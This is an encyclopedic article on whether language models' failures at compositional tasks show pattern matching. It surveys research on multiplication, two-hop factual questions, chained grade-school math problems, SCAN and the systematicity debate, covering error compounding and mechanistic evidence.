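# Compositional reasoning failures as evidence of pattern matching in language models

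## What the failures are and what they are said to show

A large language model is a neural network that generates text to follow the text it is given. Such a model often solves a problem in arithmetic, logic or planning but fails a longer or slightly altered one that requires the same steps. Some researchers infer that the models match new problems to solutions in their training data and never learned a method for solving them. Others attribute the failures to the tests, or to causes that would make even a system that had learned the method fail.

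*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) on two calculations that each take one multiplication and one addition. The model correctly answered 622.4 when asked to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, but when asked to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The first calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit and is common on the internet, while the second has no special use. McCoy and colleagues take the contrast as a sign that models do better on tasks that are frequent in their training text, even when a rare task is no more complex. The wrong answer is smaller than 328 × 7/5, which is 459.2, so the model did not merely forget to add 31, but we can't tell from the answer whether it multiplied incorrectly or guessed.

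*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), distinguishes two forms of these failures. A model may do plainly badly at a task, or it may do well at the task but much worse after a minor change to it. Song and colleagues say it is still controversial whether models that succeed at reasoning tasks use anything like a human procedure, and they leave the question open.

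### Terms

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, pieces of text that may each be a word, part of a word or a few digits. A long number may take up several tokens. In the first and longest phase of training, the model learns *next-token prediction*. The training process takes stretches of text, mostly from the internet, and adjusts the network's weights so that the token that came next in each one gets a higher probability. A second phase, instruction tuning, then fits the model's answers to what people prefer. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the first phase does more to shape a model because it is so much longer. They view GPT-4 doing arithmetic as a "statistical next-word prediction system being used to solve math problems."

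Experimenters can help a model with a task in several ways. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further on examples of the task, which changes its weights. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged. The experimenter puts the question in the model's input, either alone (zero-shot) or after a few solved examples (few-shot). The experimenter can also have the model produce *written steps*, the intermediate results on the way to an answer. Written steps are called a scratchpad if their format is fixed and a chain of thought if it is free. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained further, usually by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful attempts), to write long chains of thought before it answers. McCoy and colleagues made their conjecture before such models existed, and how far the conjecture applies to them is an open question.

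A test problem is *in-distribution* if it resembles the training examples in size and kind, and *out-of-distribution* otherwise. For a model fine-tuned to multiply numbers of up to three digits, a new problem with three-digit numbers is in-distribution and one with five-digit numbers is out-of-distribution. The distinction is harder to make for a model trained on much of the internet, because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained. This also makes it hard to rule out *contamination*, which occurs when the training data includes test questions or near copies of them, so that a good score may reflect stored answers. One remedy is to use a *template variant*, which changes the names or numbers in a test question but keeps its structure.

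A *compositional problem* takes several simpler steps to solve, with later steps using the results of earlier ones. A very small example is multiplying a number by 7/5 and then adding 31. A *general procedure*, such as long multiplication, gives the right answer to every problem of a given type, whatever its size or numbers. The *pattern-matching hypothesis* is the claim that a model answers by matching a problem to solutions or partial solutions from its training, without having learned a general procedure.

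### Four ways to multiply 347 by 86

That hypothesis is vague. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) complain in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* that studies of model behavior commonly discuss pattern matching without defining it precisely, which leaves it unclear what should count. One multiplication problem can be used to distinguish four things that the phrase can mean or that people confuse with it. The school method for 347 × 86 multiplies 347 by 6 to get 2,082, multiplies 347 by 80 to get 27,760, and adds the two results to get 29,842.

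A model might have the answer stored. If the line "347 × 86 = 29,842" occurs often enough in the training text, the model can reproduce it without doing any arithmetic. Such a model would do well on products that are common in the text but would have no way to answer a rare one, such as 348 × 86.

A model might instead store pieces of computation and string them together. Suppose the training data contain 347 × 6 in one worked problem, 347 × 8 in another and the closing addition in a third. The model could then combine these pieces to correctly compute a product that never appeared whole in the data, but it would fail on 347 × 96 if 347 × 9 was missing. Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) defend this version of the hypothesis in *Faith and Fate*. They represent an algorithm's run on one input as a *computation graph*, in which each value is a node with arrows coming from the values used to compute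 it. They call it *subgraph matching* when a model reproduces parts of such graphs from its training.

A model could also multiply using rules of thumb. The last two digits of a product depend only on the last two digits of each factor, so 347 × 86 ends in 42, because 47 × 86 is 4,042. Since 350 × 86 is 30,100, the answer is probably between 29,000 and 30,000. Those two rules don't determine the hundreds digit, so a model that relied on them might print 29,542. With more rules, each good for a narrower range of inputs, it could get most short products right without doing anything like long multiplication. It would also have no stored answers or working, so evidence against recall would not rule out this explanation.

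Or the model might run long multiplication and occasionally get a step wrong. If it drops the last carry in 347 × 6, it gets 1,882 for that line, and the total will be 29,642 even if every later step is correct. Researchers call it *error propagation* when a correctly performed step gives a wrong value because an earlier value was wrong. This model is not matching patterns at all, but its answer is right at both ends and wrong in the middle, just like the 29,542 that came from rules of thumb. Nobody could tell from the two numbers which mechanism produced which.

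To tell the mechanisms apart, an experimenter has to vary the problems and measure how accuracy changes, read the model's written steps, or look inside the network. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) work out what each mechanism predicts for shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes more operations as the shift grows to 13, after which it is quicker to go round the alphabet the other way. A shift of 13 is also the most common online, where forum users use it to hide spoilers. A model that follows the procedure perfectly should therefore be fully accurate at every shift, one that follows it with occasional errors should be least accurate around 13, and one that relies on memorization should be most accurate at exactly 13. They also consider an influence missing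 from the multiplication example, which is that a model that leans toward likely text will do better when the hidden message is a common word than when it is gibberish. Prabhakar and colleagues note that more than one of these explanations can hold at once, so a single accuracy curve may show the effects of several.

Chang and colleagues make the notion of pattern matching more precise by looking at the training data rather than the model. They treat two fragments of input as equivalent if the fragments share at least *k* contexts in the data and lead to the same result in every context they share. Suppose the data include (3 + 5) × 4 = 32 and (2 + 6) × 4 = 32. With *k* = 1, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 are equivalent, so if the data also include (2 + 6) × 7 = 56, a learner can answer (3 + 5) × 7 by substitution. The *coverage* of the data is the set of all inputs that such substitutions can reach from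 the training examples, and Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalization within it.

Pattern matching in this sense can handle new problems, so success on a new problem does not by itself refute it. A learner that gets beyond the coverage also need not have a general procedure. Chang and colleagues list two other mechanisms, without claiming that the list is complete. One is exploiting a property such as commutativity, which would give (5 + 3) × 7 even if 5 + 3 never occurred in training. The other is reusing one operation at different places in a problem.

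### The inference and its rivals

The argument from failures to pattern matching has this form:

1. A system that had learned the general procedure would apply it to problems of any size and with any numbers.
2. The model's accuracy falls when the problems grow, or when someone alters the numbers.
3. So the model did not learn the general procedure.

Dziri and colleagues base this argument on the size of problems, while Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, base it on altered numbers in grade-school word problems. Both also propose that the models draw on computations from their training data. That claim needs separate support, because a model without a general procedure could be using rules of thumb, another mechanism on Chang and colleagues' list, or a procedure that works for any numbers up to a certain length but fails on longer ones. Increasing a problem's size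 and altering its numbers are separate tests, and a model can pass one while failing the other.

Premise 1 is true of procedures and false of most things that carry them out. Someone who has mastered long multiplication will still make mistakes with ten-digit factors, and will probably give up if there is no paper. Call the probability that a model gets one step wrong, when all earlier steps are right, its *per-step error rate*, ε. If ε is the same at every step and no error ever cancels out, the chance of a right answer after *n* steps is

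(1 − ε)ⁿ.

Multiplying two-digit numbers takes 4 one-digit multiplications, and multiplying five-digit numbers takes 25. If the error rate per step, ε, is 5 percent, and only those multiplications are counted, accuracy would be about 81 percent on the short problems and 28 percent on the long ones, even though the model runs the same procedure on both. Compounding errors, which Dziri and colleagues propose as a second hypothesis alongside pattern matching, can therefore produce a steep fall in accuracy on their own. But a constant error rate cannot easily explain near-perfect accuracy up to the largest size in training and almost none just past it. A defender of the compounding-errors explanation could say that ε jumps at that point, but would have to explain why.

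Premise 1 also assumes that the system has room to run the procedure. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that put each token through a fixed number of layers. If a transformer has to answer at once, it can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence, and a long enough problem will exceed that limit whatever the model has learned. Writing out steps raises the limit because the model can use its intermediate results as input. A failure without written steps is therefore weaker evidence than a failure with them. A cap on output length can have the same effect as a shortage of layers.

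The other rival explanations challenge premise 2, which assumes that only the size or the numbers changed. The number formatting may have changed too. A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, may leave 347 whole but split a longer number in two at a point unrelated to its place-value columns, so the model receives the longer problem in a different form. An altered question may also be ambiguous, with a second reading that makes the supposedly wrong answer right. Or the new test set may be harder. Replacing 300 × 80 with 347 × 86 keeps the outline of the problem but introduces carries.

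If contamination raised a model's score on the original questions because the model had stored some of their answers, a drop on template variants shows that the first score was too high. The score on the variants is then the better measure of the model, since stored answers to the originals cannot explain it. None of these rival explanations shows that a model did learn the procedure, but they do mean that a fall in accuracy does not settle whether it did.

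### The older debate on systematicity

This dispute is decades older than language models. In 1988, Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* attacked connectionism, the program of modeling the mind as a neural network. Their best-known argument is about *systematicity*, their term for the way the ability to understand some sentences is tied to the ability to understand certain others. No English speaker understands "John loves the girl" but not "the girl loves John." Someone who had learned English from an enormous phrase book might, because any page of a phrase book can be learned without the rest. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that thoughts, like sentences, are built from parts that recombine, and that the networks of their day had no such parts. A later article, *Systematicity redux*, presents the challenge as a dilemma in which networks either fail to explain systematicity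 or explain it by implementing the symbol system they were supposed to replace. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, answered that connectionists had made many attempts to build structured representations into networks, so structure could not be the main point of disagreement.

Fodor and Pylyshyn also reject an argument about people that has the same form as the one about language models. The connectionists David Rumelhart and James McClelland had observed that people get lost in sentences such as "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved," and took this as a reason to doubt that recursive rules are central to human thought. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that such failures show limits of memory and attention, not of what the person knows. They compared knowing a language to knowing addition, which covers an unbounded number of sums, and noted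 that more time, more motivation or pencil and paper will often improve a speaker's performance. Fodor and Pylyshyn, the most famous critics of neural networks, therefore did not accept premise 1 in its bare form.

They would not have made the same allowance for a network. A Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, remains the same machine when it gets more tape, whereas giving a 1980s network more memory meant adding units, which made it a different network. Written steps weaken that contrast, because a language model can put intermediate results into its own input, up to a maximum length, without any change to its weights. It can therefore be given the pencil-and-paper test.

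Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the old argument experimentally. They trained recurrent networks, which process a sequence one item at a time, on SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump around right," each with one correct sequence of actions. When the test commands were chosen at random and held back from training, the best networks got nearly all of them right. When the test commands needed longer action sequences than any in training, the networks mostly failed. They failed almost completely when "jump" appeared only by itself in training and the test used it in combinations, such as "jump twice," that had appeared in training with other verbs. Lake and Baroni conclude that the networks can mix and match familiar material but do not extract rules, such as the rule that "twice" means doing whatever comes before it two times.

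Lake and Baroni anticipate an obvious objection, that machine learning promises good results only when training and test data come from the same distribution. They answer that the training data held enough evidence for the rules, and that anyone who had grasped the rules would find the two sets much alike. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a direct response, argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. Lake and Baroni also concede that a network might lack evidence that jumping is the same kind of action as walking. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), they and João Loula then built new splits that only rearranged familiar words, found more systematic generalization than before, and still judged that the networks had not learned compositionally. SCAN was in one respect easier to interpret than most tests of large language models, because Lake and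 Baroni had made the whole training set and knew exactly which combinations were new.

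## Two-step questions whose parts a model can answer

Outsiders who test a large language model can't be sure which combinations of facts are new to it, but they can check whether it can answer each part of a question separately. If a model correctly answers "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" (Mary Shelley) and "Where was Mary Shelley born?" (London) but gives a wrong answer to "Where was the author of *Frankenstein* born?", missing knowledge cannot explain the mistake. Researchers call the combined question a *two-hop* question because answering it takes two lookups. Mary Shelley, whose name does not appear in the question, is the *bridge* between them.

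### The compositionality gap

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, asked two-hop questions of GPT-3, a family of OpenAI models of different sizes. They wanted pairs of facts that a model had probably seen separately but not together, so they joined facts about celebrities, such as country of birth, to encyclopedic facts, such as that country's calling code. They also asked each part separately. The *compositionality gap* is the share of two-hop questions a model gets wrong, counting only those whose parts it answers correctly. If a model answers both parts correctly for 600 of 1,000 questions, and gets 360 of those 600 two-hop questions right, its gap is 240/600, or 40 percent.

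GPT-3's actual gap was about 40 percent, according to *Understanding and Patching Compositional Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), and it did not shrink as the models grew. Larger models did better on both kinds of question, but their one-hop accuracy rose faster. In the invented example, a larger model might answer both parts for 800 questions instead of 600, and get 480 of the two-hop questions right instead of 360. The gap would still be 40 percent. Press and colleagues concluded that larger models recall more facts without getting correspondingly better at combining them.

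GPT-3's successes also need explaining, because a model that only had stored answers would fail on nearly every combination of facts that nobody had written down. Either GPT-3 could combine some facts, or its training text contained more of the combinations than Press and colleagues supposed. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) write in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that memorized answers can explain most, but not all, of models' success on real-world two-hop questions when they answer immediately.

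Press and colleagues also found that the gap narrows when a model writes out its steps, and they proposed a prompting method, *self-ask*, that improved on ordinary chain of thought. The solved examples in a self-ask prompt show a follow-up question, its answer, any further follow-up questions, and then the final answer. A model that imitates them would write "Who wrote *Frankenstein*?" and "Mary Shelley," then "Where was Mary Shelley born?" and "London." Because each follow-up question is complete on its own, a program can also send it to a search engine, which raised accuracy further.

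Self-ask replaces one two-hop question with two one-hop questions that the model could already answer, so it adds no facts to the model. Writing out the steps also gives a transformer more computation. When self-ask repairs a failure, the original failure is therefore evidence of what the model can do in one go, but very weak evidence of whether it can combine facts at all.

The gap is smaller in some newer models. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, measured it on four tasks, such as naming the capital of a national park's country. It fell from 72 percent in the smallest Llama 3 model, with 1 billion parameters, to 39 percent in the largest, with 405 billion. All of that improvement came below 70 billion parameters. They showed the models each task with ten solved input-output pairs instead of a full question, so their figures are not directly comparable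 with GPT-3's.

Khandelwal and Pavlick also gave two reasoning models up to 2,000 tokens for written reasoning. OpenAI's o4-mini had a gap of 18 percent, against 49 percent for GPT-4o, a model of the same generation without reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1 had a gap of 31 percent, against 41 percent for DeepSeek-V3. They warn that the cause of o4-mini's improvement is hard to determine because the model is proprietary. The remaining gap is harder to attribute to the difficulty of combining steps without writing them down, since these models could write out the intermediate answer.

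### Chained grade-school problems

Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, tested composition in models that write out their work. They took 1,200 word problems from the test set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math problems, and chained them in pairs so that the answer to one became a number in the next. In one pair, the first problem says that 27 unicorns are left in the world, a third of them live in the Scottish Highlands, and two thirds of the Scottish ones are female, which makes 6 female Scottish unicorns. The second problem says that Peter's locker is X cubic inches, a quarter as big as Zack's, which is half as big as Timothy's. X is the answer to the first problem, so Timothy's locker is 6 × 4 × 2 = 48 cubic inches. The prompt contained eight solved pairs and asked for step-by-step solutions, so a model would write down the 6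 before using it in the second problem.

Even if chaining does no harm, a model should do worse on pairs than on single problems, because it has two chances to fail. Let S₁ be its accuracy on the opening problems alone, and S₂ its accuracy on the follow-up problems when the correct number is already filled in. If success on one is independent of success on the other, the model should solve a share S₁ × S₂ of the pairs. Hosseini and colleagues subtract this product from the measured accuracy on pairs, S_comp, to get the *reasoning gap*:

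Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂.

If a model has S₁ = 0.90 and S₂ = 0.85, the product is 0.765, so a score of 76 percent on the pairs would be about as expected, even though it is well below both single scores. A score of 60 percent would give Δ = −0.165, meaning that the model solved 16.5 percentage points fewer pairs than expected from its separate scores.

This baseline already allows for compounding errors. A model with a constant per-step error rate would make errors as often in each half of a pair as on the same problem alone, so its accuracy on pairs would be close to the product. A clearly negative Δ means that something about the combination made the model more error-prone. The product also assumes that hard problems are not paired with each other more often than chance. This is reasonable here because Hosseini and colleagues chose pairs to keep the new answers positive whole numbers not far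 from the old ones.

Most of the models tested had a gap, including models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral, Phi and Qwen2.5 families. The gap was much smaller in the best proprietary models of 2024 than in small or cheap ones. GPT-4o mini nearly matched GPT-4o on GSM8K but fell well behind it on the paired questions, and across four model families the cheaper model's gap was 2 to 12 times as large as the more expensive model's. Specialized training in math did not remove the gap. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-IT solved more than 80 percent of a set of high-school competition problems but less than 60 percent of the grade-school pairs.

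Most models did about as well on the follow-up problems with changed numbers as on the originals, so stored answers to GSM8K do not explain these results. Hosseini and colleagues found two other sources of error. Some models failed the opening problem because another problem came after it in the prompt, often by overlooking a word such as "each" or "per month." Models that had solved the opening problem also solved the follow-up less often than when it appeared alone. Placing an unrelated problem before the follow-up lowered accuracy only a little, so the extra text can't fully explain this second drop, which occurred when the model had to use its own earlier answer.

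The researchers suspect that some models have become too specialized in problems that look like GSM8K, and a training experiment is consistent with this. When they fine-tuned Gemma 2 27B on GSM8K solutions, its accuracy on pairs rose for up to 100 training steps and had dropped by step 400, while its accuracy on single GSM8K problems kept rising. This is decent evidence for pattern matching, at least in the loose sense of a skill tied to a familiar format. But it applies to particular models and training recipes, and the best models of the same year had much less of the problem.

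*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports gaps in later models, including DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, on families of math problems with tests for the intermediate steps. In 33 to 48 percent of the families, depending on the model, the model passed those tests but could not solve the full problem, even when given an outline of the solution and the intermediate answers. However, the model may be failing at a last step that the tests don't cover.

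### Combining facts silently

Real-world facts make a poor test of whether a model can combine facts without written steps, because the answer to the combined question may already be in its training text. Balesni and colleagues therefore invented 693 triplets, each with a person, the person's spouse and the spouse's city of birth. For instance, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B Instruct and GPT-4o, on the separate facts, with 30 paraphrases of each. For 450 of the triplets, the training data also included the two-hop question ("In which city was Russ's spouse born?"), answered both with and without written steps. They then tested the models on the two-hop question for the other 243 triplets.

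All four models learned the separate facts and did well when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they didn't. The order in which the layers store the facts doesn't seem to explain this failure. A transformer goes through its layers once, in order, so it can't use Hay to look up Showing if it finds Hay too late. But if facts sat in random layers, about half the pairs would be in a usable order, and accuracy should be around 50 percent. Balesni and colleagues also forced Llama to store the facts about spouses in earlier layers than the facts about cities, and it still failed.

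The same model could silently combine two invented facts if both appeared in one training document or in the prompt. It could also sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one. For example, it might learn that the fictional Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala, then be asked who created her favorite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it correctly answered over 99 percent of the questions about the invented fact, about 65 percent of those about the real one, and about 20 percent of the two-hop questions. The product baseline, which assumes that combining the facts adds no errors, is roughly 64 percent. Still, no training text could have contained the answers about fictional people, so Balesni and colleagues take the 20 percent as proof that a language model can do two-hop reasoning silently. They do not know why having one real fact matters so much.

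Models can also fail when the facts are in the prompt. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, a prompt of seven short sentences. Three gave birth years, three said that one person was born in the same year as another, and the last asked for a birth year that the model could find only through such a link. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Only the transformers did better than guessing, at about 50 percent, and adding 500 tokens of background text removed most of that advantage.

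Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, also found that language models tend to fall to random guessing when the prompt contains distracting premises. But when they trained a three-layer transformer on the task, it guessed at random for a long time and then suddenly reached 100 percent accuracy. Since a small transformer can learn the task, ordinary training is more likely than the architecture to be the cause of this particular failure.

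### What small networks learn from composed examples

Researchers who train a network from scratch, as Lake and Baroni did, know everything in its training data. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts in symbolic form. The training data included every fact by itself, but only some of the facts also appeared in two-hop questions. Whether the network could answer a new two-hop question depended on the second fact. If that fact had also come second in some training question, the network eventually did well, or made partial progress when the first fact had appeared only by itself. If the second fact had appeared only by itself, accuracy stayed near chance however long training went on.

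Zhang and colleagues attribute this to what each part of the network is trained to do. When the model learns a separate fact such as Mary Shelley's birthplace, its lower layers retrieve London and its upper layers only have to output it. In a two-hop question, the lower layers retrieve Mary Shelley, so the upper layers must retrieve her birthplace, which learning separate facts never trains them to do.

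The results fit pattern matching as Chang and colleagues define it. Suppose a training question asks for the birthplace of Percy Shelley's wife. The network can then answer the question about the author of *Frankenstein* by swapping one description of Mary Shelley for the other. Such a swap doesn't help if no training question asked for her birthplace as its second step. But when Zhang and colleagues made the network run the same layers twice, so that the second lookup could reuse what the network had learned for the first, it generalized to the questions it had failed before.

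Other designs have worked less well. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, tested models on questions whose bridge appears in no two-hop training example. A standard transformer and an ordinary looped one both answered almost none correctly. Two variants of a new design answered almost all of them correctly. The design passes the bridge to the second loop in the form the network uses for an input word, which is close to writing the bridge down. It worked only when training rewarded the answer alone. When the network had to predict every token, as language models do, its accuracy rose and then declined.

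The best support for pattern matching comes from Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*. They trained versions of GPT-2, a small older model, on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The model correctly answered 97 percent of one-hop questions and about 1 percent of two-hop questions, such as when someone's friend was born. They then added two-hop statements about some of the people to the training text. Accuracy on two-hop questions held out from fine-tuning rose to as much as 76 percent for those people, but stayed at 1 or 2 percent for everyone else in all nine formats they tried.

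Karmim and colleagues infer that the model learned associations about particular people rather than a reusable way of combining facts. Two results support this. Statements that named the bridge did not improve accuracy by themselves, while statements that left it out, as the test questions do, raised accuracy to between 54 and 71 percent. Accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at about 1 percent, even for the people in the added statements. However, the models had at most 774 million parameters, and the text was artificial. The researchers leave open whether related facts that occur near each other in long natural documents could have the same effect as the added statements.

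### Traces of the bridge

Accuracy alone can't show whether a model found the bridge before answering correctly. Khandelwal and Pavlick looked for it in Llama 3 3B with the *logit lens*, a technique that converts a network's state at a middle layer into words, as if that layer were the last. When the model gave the Spanish word for the opposite of an English one, the English opposite typically appeared in the middle layers before the Spanish answer did. When it gave the birth year of a film's director, they found no trace of the director. Tasks with a visible bridge were only slightly more likely to have high accuracy. Khandelwal and Pavlick conclude that the model sometimes finds the bridge first and sometimes goes directly to the answer, and that it tends to skip the bridge when a single fixed shift in its internal vectors leads from the input to the answer.

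Wrong answers are harder to interpret. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on 20 chains of real facts. The models could answer nearly all the parts but only about half of the combined questions. When they failed, they typically gave the bridge as the answer, such as "Denmark" for the capital of Hamlet's country. A model would make this error if it stopped after one lookup, but also if it merely associated Hamlet with Denmark.

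Larger models also show signs of real composition. *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models* (2025) gives evidence that Gemma-2-27B, after 20 solved examples that never mention a bridge, first represents the bridge and then the answer. Balesni and colleagues cite a study of the circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku that found both true two-hop reasoning and shortcuts. "Pattern matching" may therefore describe only some of a single model's correct answers.

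## Multiplication, logic puzzles and dynamic programming: accuracy as problems grow

Multiplication can show how accuracy changes as a problem gets longer, unlike two-hop questions, which always have two steps. Adding a digit to each factor adds more steps of the same kinds, so anyone who knows the method knows everything the longer problem requires. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri and colleagues took three tasks that a known algorithm always solves, represented each problem as a computation graph, and measured how accuracy changed as the graphs grew. They also trained GPT-3 on very large numbers of small problems to see whether it would then solve bigger ones.

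### From an algorithm to a graph

A computation graph represents one run of an algorithm, with a node for each value. The nodes with no incoming arrows are the inputs. Every other value comes from applying one basic operation, such as adding or taking the last digit, to the values whose arrows point to it. The last node is the answer.

Dziri and colleagues use 7 × 49 as their example. If the graph follows the school method, it can have these nine nodes:

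- 7, 4 and 9, the digits of the input
- 63, which is 7 × 9
- 3, the last digit of 63
- 6, the carry from 63
- 28, which is 7 × 4
- 34, which is 28 plus the carry
- 343, which comes from writing 34 in front of the 3

Three measures describe the size and shape of such a graph. A node's layer number is the length of the longest path to it from any input, and the *reasoning depth* is the largest layer number in the graph. The longest path here runs from 9 to 63, to the carry 6, to 34 and to 343, so the depth is 4. Depth is a proxy for how many operations must happen in sequence.

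*Reasoning width* is a proxy for how many values the solver has to track at once. It is the largest number of nodes that have the same shortest distance from an input. In this graph, the three inputs are at distance 0, two nodes (63 and 28) are at distance 1, three (3, 6 and 34) are at distance 2, and the answer is at distance 3. No distance has more than three nodes, so the width is 3. *Average parallelism* is the number of nodes divided by the depth, which is 9/4, or 2.25.

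All of these numbers describe an algorithm for solving the problem rather than the problem itself. Someone who works out 7 × 49 as 7 × 50 − 7 needs fewer operations and gets a different graph, and a neural network may do something that no textbook describes. If a model makes more errors on deeper graphs, this shows that problems that are long by the school method are hard for the model, but not that the model was using that method.

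The graph also shows how to order the steps in a scratchpad. A language model writes from left to right, so each value has to come after the values it depends on. For 7 × 49, the carry has to come before 34. A model that reproduces such a scratchpad correctly has carried out the algorithm in its written output, regardless of what happened inside the network.

### The three tasks

The multiplication problems had factors of one to five digits, so the shortest needed one single-digit multiplication and the longest needed 25, plus carries and additions.

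The second task was Einstein's puzzle, a logic puzzle that *Life International* magazine published in 1962. The houses in a row differ in attributes such as color and the owner's nationality, and the solver uses clues to work out which attributes each house has. In a version with two houses, the clues might be that the red house is to the left of the green one and that the Englishman lives in the red house. The first house must then be red and the second green, so the Englishman lives in the first house and the other owner lives in the second.

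The number of ways to fill in a puzzle's table grows quickly with the puzzle's size. Ignoring the clues, there are (*n*!)ᵐ ways for *n* houses and *m* attributes. That is 4 ways for two houses with two attributes, 331,776 for four houses with four, and about 25 billion for five houses with five. Guessing therefore has almost no chance of solving the larger puzzles, though a solver who combines the clues well never has to go through these possibilities.

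The third task was to choose numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible and no two are neighbors. For the list 4, 5, 4, taking the largest number first gives 5, but the best choice is the two 4s, which add up to 8. *Dynamic programming* solves such a problem by solving smaller versions of it and reusing the results. The solver starts from the right, where the best sum from the last number alone is 4. The best sum from the last two numbers is 5, because only one of two neighbors can be chosen. For the whole list, the solver compares that 5 with the first 4 plus the best sum from the last number, which is 8, and keeps the larger sum. A second pass from left to right then identifies which numbers to take.

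The numbers in the lists ranged only from −5 to 5, so arithmetic slips are less likely to explain failures on this task than on multiplication, where a model has to handle long numbers.

### Accuracy without further training

In zero-shot tests in early 2023, ChatGPT was correct 55 percent of the time when multiplying two three-digit numbers, and GPT-4 was correct 59 percent of the time. With two four-digit numbers, GPT-4's accuracy was 4 percent, according to Dziri and colleagues.

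Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, got similar results even though they put five solved examples in the prompt. When the models had to answer without written steps, GPT-4 solved 4 percent of problems with four-digit factors and none with five-digit factors. GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT, solved 2 percent of the four-digit problems and none of the five-digit ones.

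GPT-4's accuracy also fell as the logic puzzles grew. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025) reports that GPT-4 always solved puzzles with two houses and two attributes, but solved 10 percent of those with four houses and four attributes and none of the full-size puzzles with five of each.

GPT-4's accuracy on long multiplication fell faster than a constant error rate would predict. It got 59 percent of three-digit problems right. Each of these takes 9 one-digit multiplications, so if they were the only source of error, the error rate would be about 5.7 percent per multiplication. At that rate, GPT-4 should have got 39 percent of four-digit problems right, which take 16 multiplications each, but it got only 4 percent. Counting additions as well makes little difference, since their number also grows roughly with the square of the number of digits.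 The steeper drop may be because GPT-4 was answering directly, and the longer products needed more operations in sequence than its layers could perform.

Written steps remove much of that restriction. When Dziri and colleagues put worked scratchpads in the prompt, GPT-4's accuracy at multiplying three-digit numbers rose from 59 to 92 percent. Much of the original failure at this size therefore came from GPT-4 lacking written steps or a reminder of the method, so it doesn't show that GPT-4 couldn't follow the procedure. On the most complex problems, accuracy stayed near zero even with scratchpads.

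In Deng and colleagues' test, GPT-4 with written steps solved 77 percent of problems with four-digit factors, 44 percent with five digits, 3 percent with seven and none with nine. If the error rate per step had stayed constant, accuracy would have fallen from 77 percent at four digits to about 66 percent at five and 45 percent at seven. The model seems to have become less reliable at each step as the numbers got longer. This could be because it had no general procedure, or because the right digit is harder to find in a longer text.

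Depth, width and parallelism don't help us decide between these explanations. In multiplication, all three tend to rise as the numbers being multiplied get longer, so we can't tell from a fall in accuracy which of them caused it.

These percentages are now mainly of historical interest because reasoning models soon did better. According to the University of Waterloo's *Q&A with the Experts* (2024), OpenAI's o1 struggled mainly beyond nine digits, whereas GPT-4o had struggled at four.

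### Fine-tuning on small problems

Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on each task to test another possible explanation for GPT-4's failures, that its training text contained too few worked multiplications. They used about 1.8 million multiplication problems, 142,000 dynamic-programming problems and 41,000 puzzles, each with its answer. GPT-3 then solved almost all new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but did very badly on larger ones.

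Accuracy on multiplication fell abruptly as the numbers grew. The training data included products of two three-digit numbers, and of a two-digit and a four-digit number. Quanta Magazine reports that when the model multiplied a four-digit number by a three-digit number, it was right 2 percent of the time. By the school method, such a problem takes 12 one-digit multiplications, compared with 9 for two three-digit numbers. No constant error rate per multiplication could produce both near-perfect accuracy over 9 multiplications and 2 percent accuracy over 12.

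Dziri took this as evidence that GPT-3 had not learned multiplication. She told Quanta that models that truly reason "should get the implicit algorithm" from the examples. This is premise 1 of the argument from failures, that a system with the general procedure would apply it to problems of any size.

The training data were close to exhaustive at the sizes they covered. There are 810,000 ways to pair a three-digit number with another, and 810,000 ways to pair a four-digit number with a two-digit one, so the 1.8 million multiplication problems were nearly the full set. The 142,000 dynamic-programming problems are equal to about 80 percent of the 177,155 possible lists with at most five numbers. GPT-3's failures therefore can't be explained by a shortage of small problems in its training data.

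But it also makes the near-perfect scores less impressive. A model that has seen most problems of a given size can do well on the rest in many ways, including by combining stored pieces of similar problems. The test on larger problems was more informative, and the training data were narrow for that test because they included many combinations of digits but only a few lengths.

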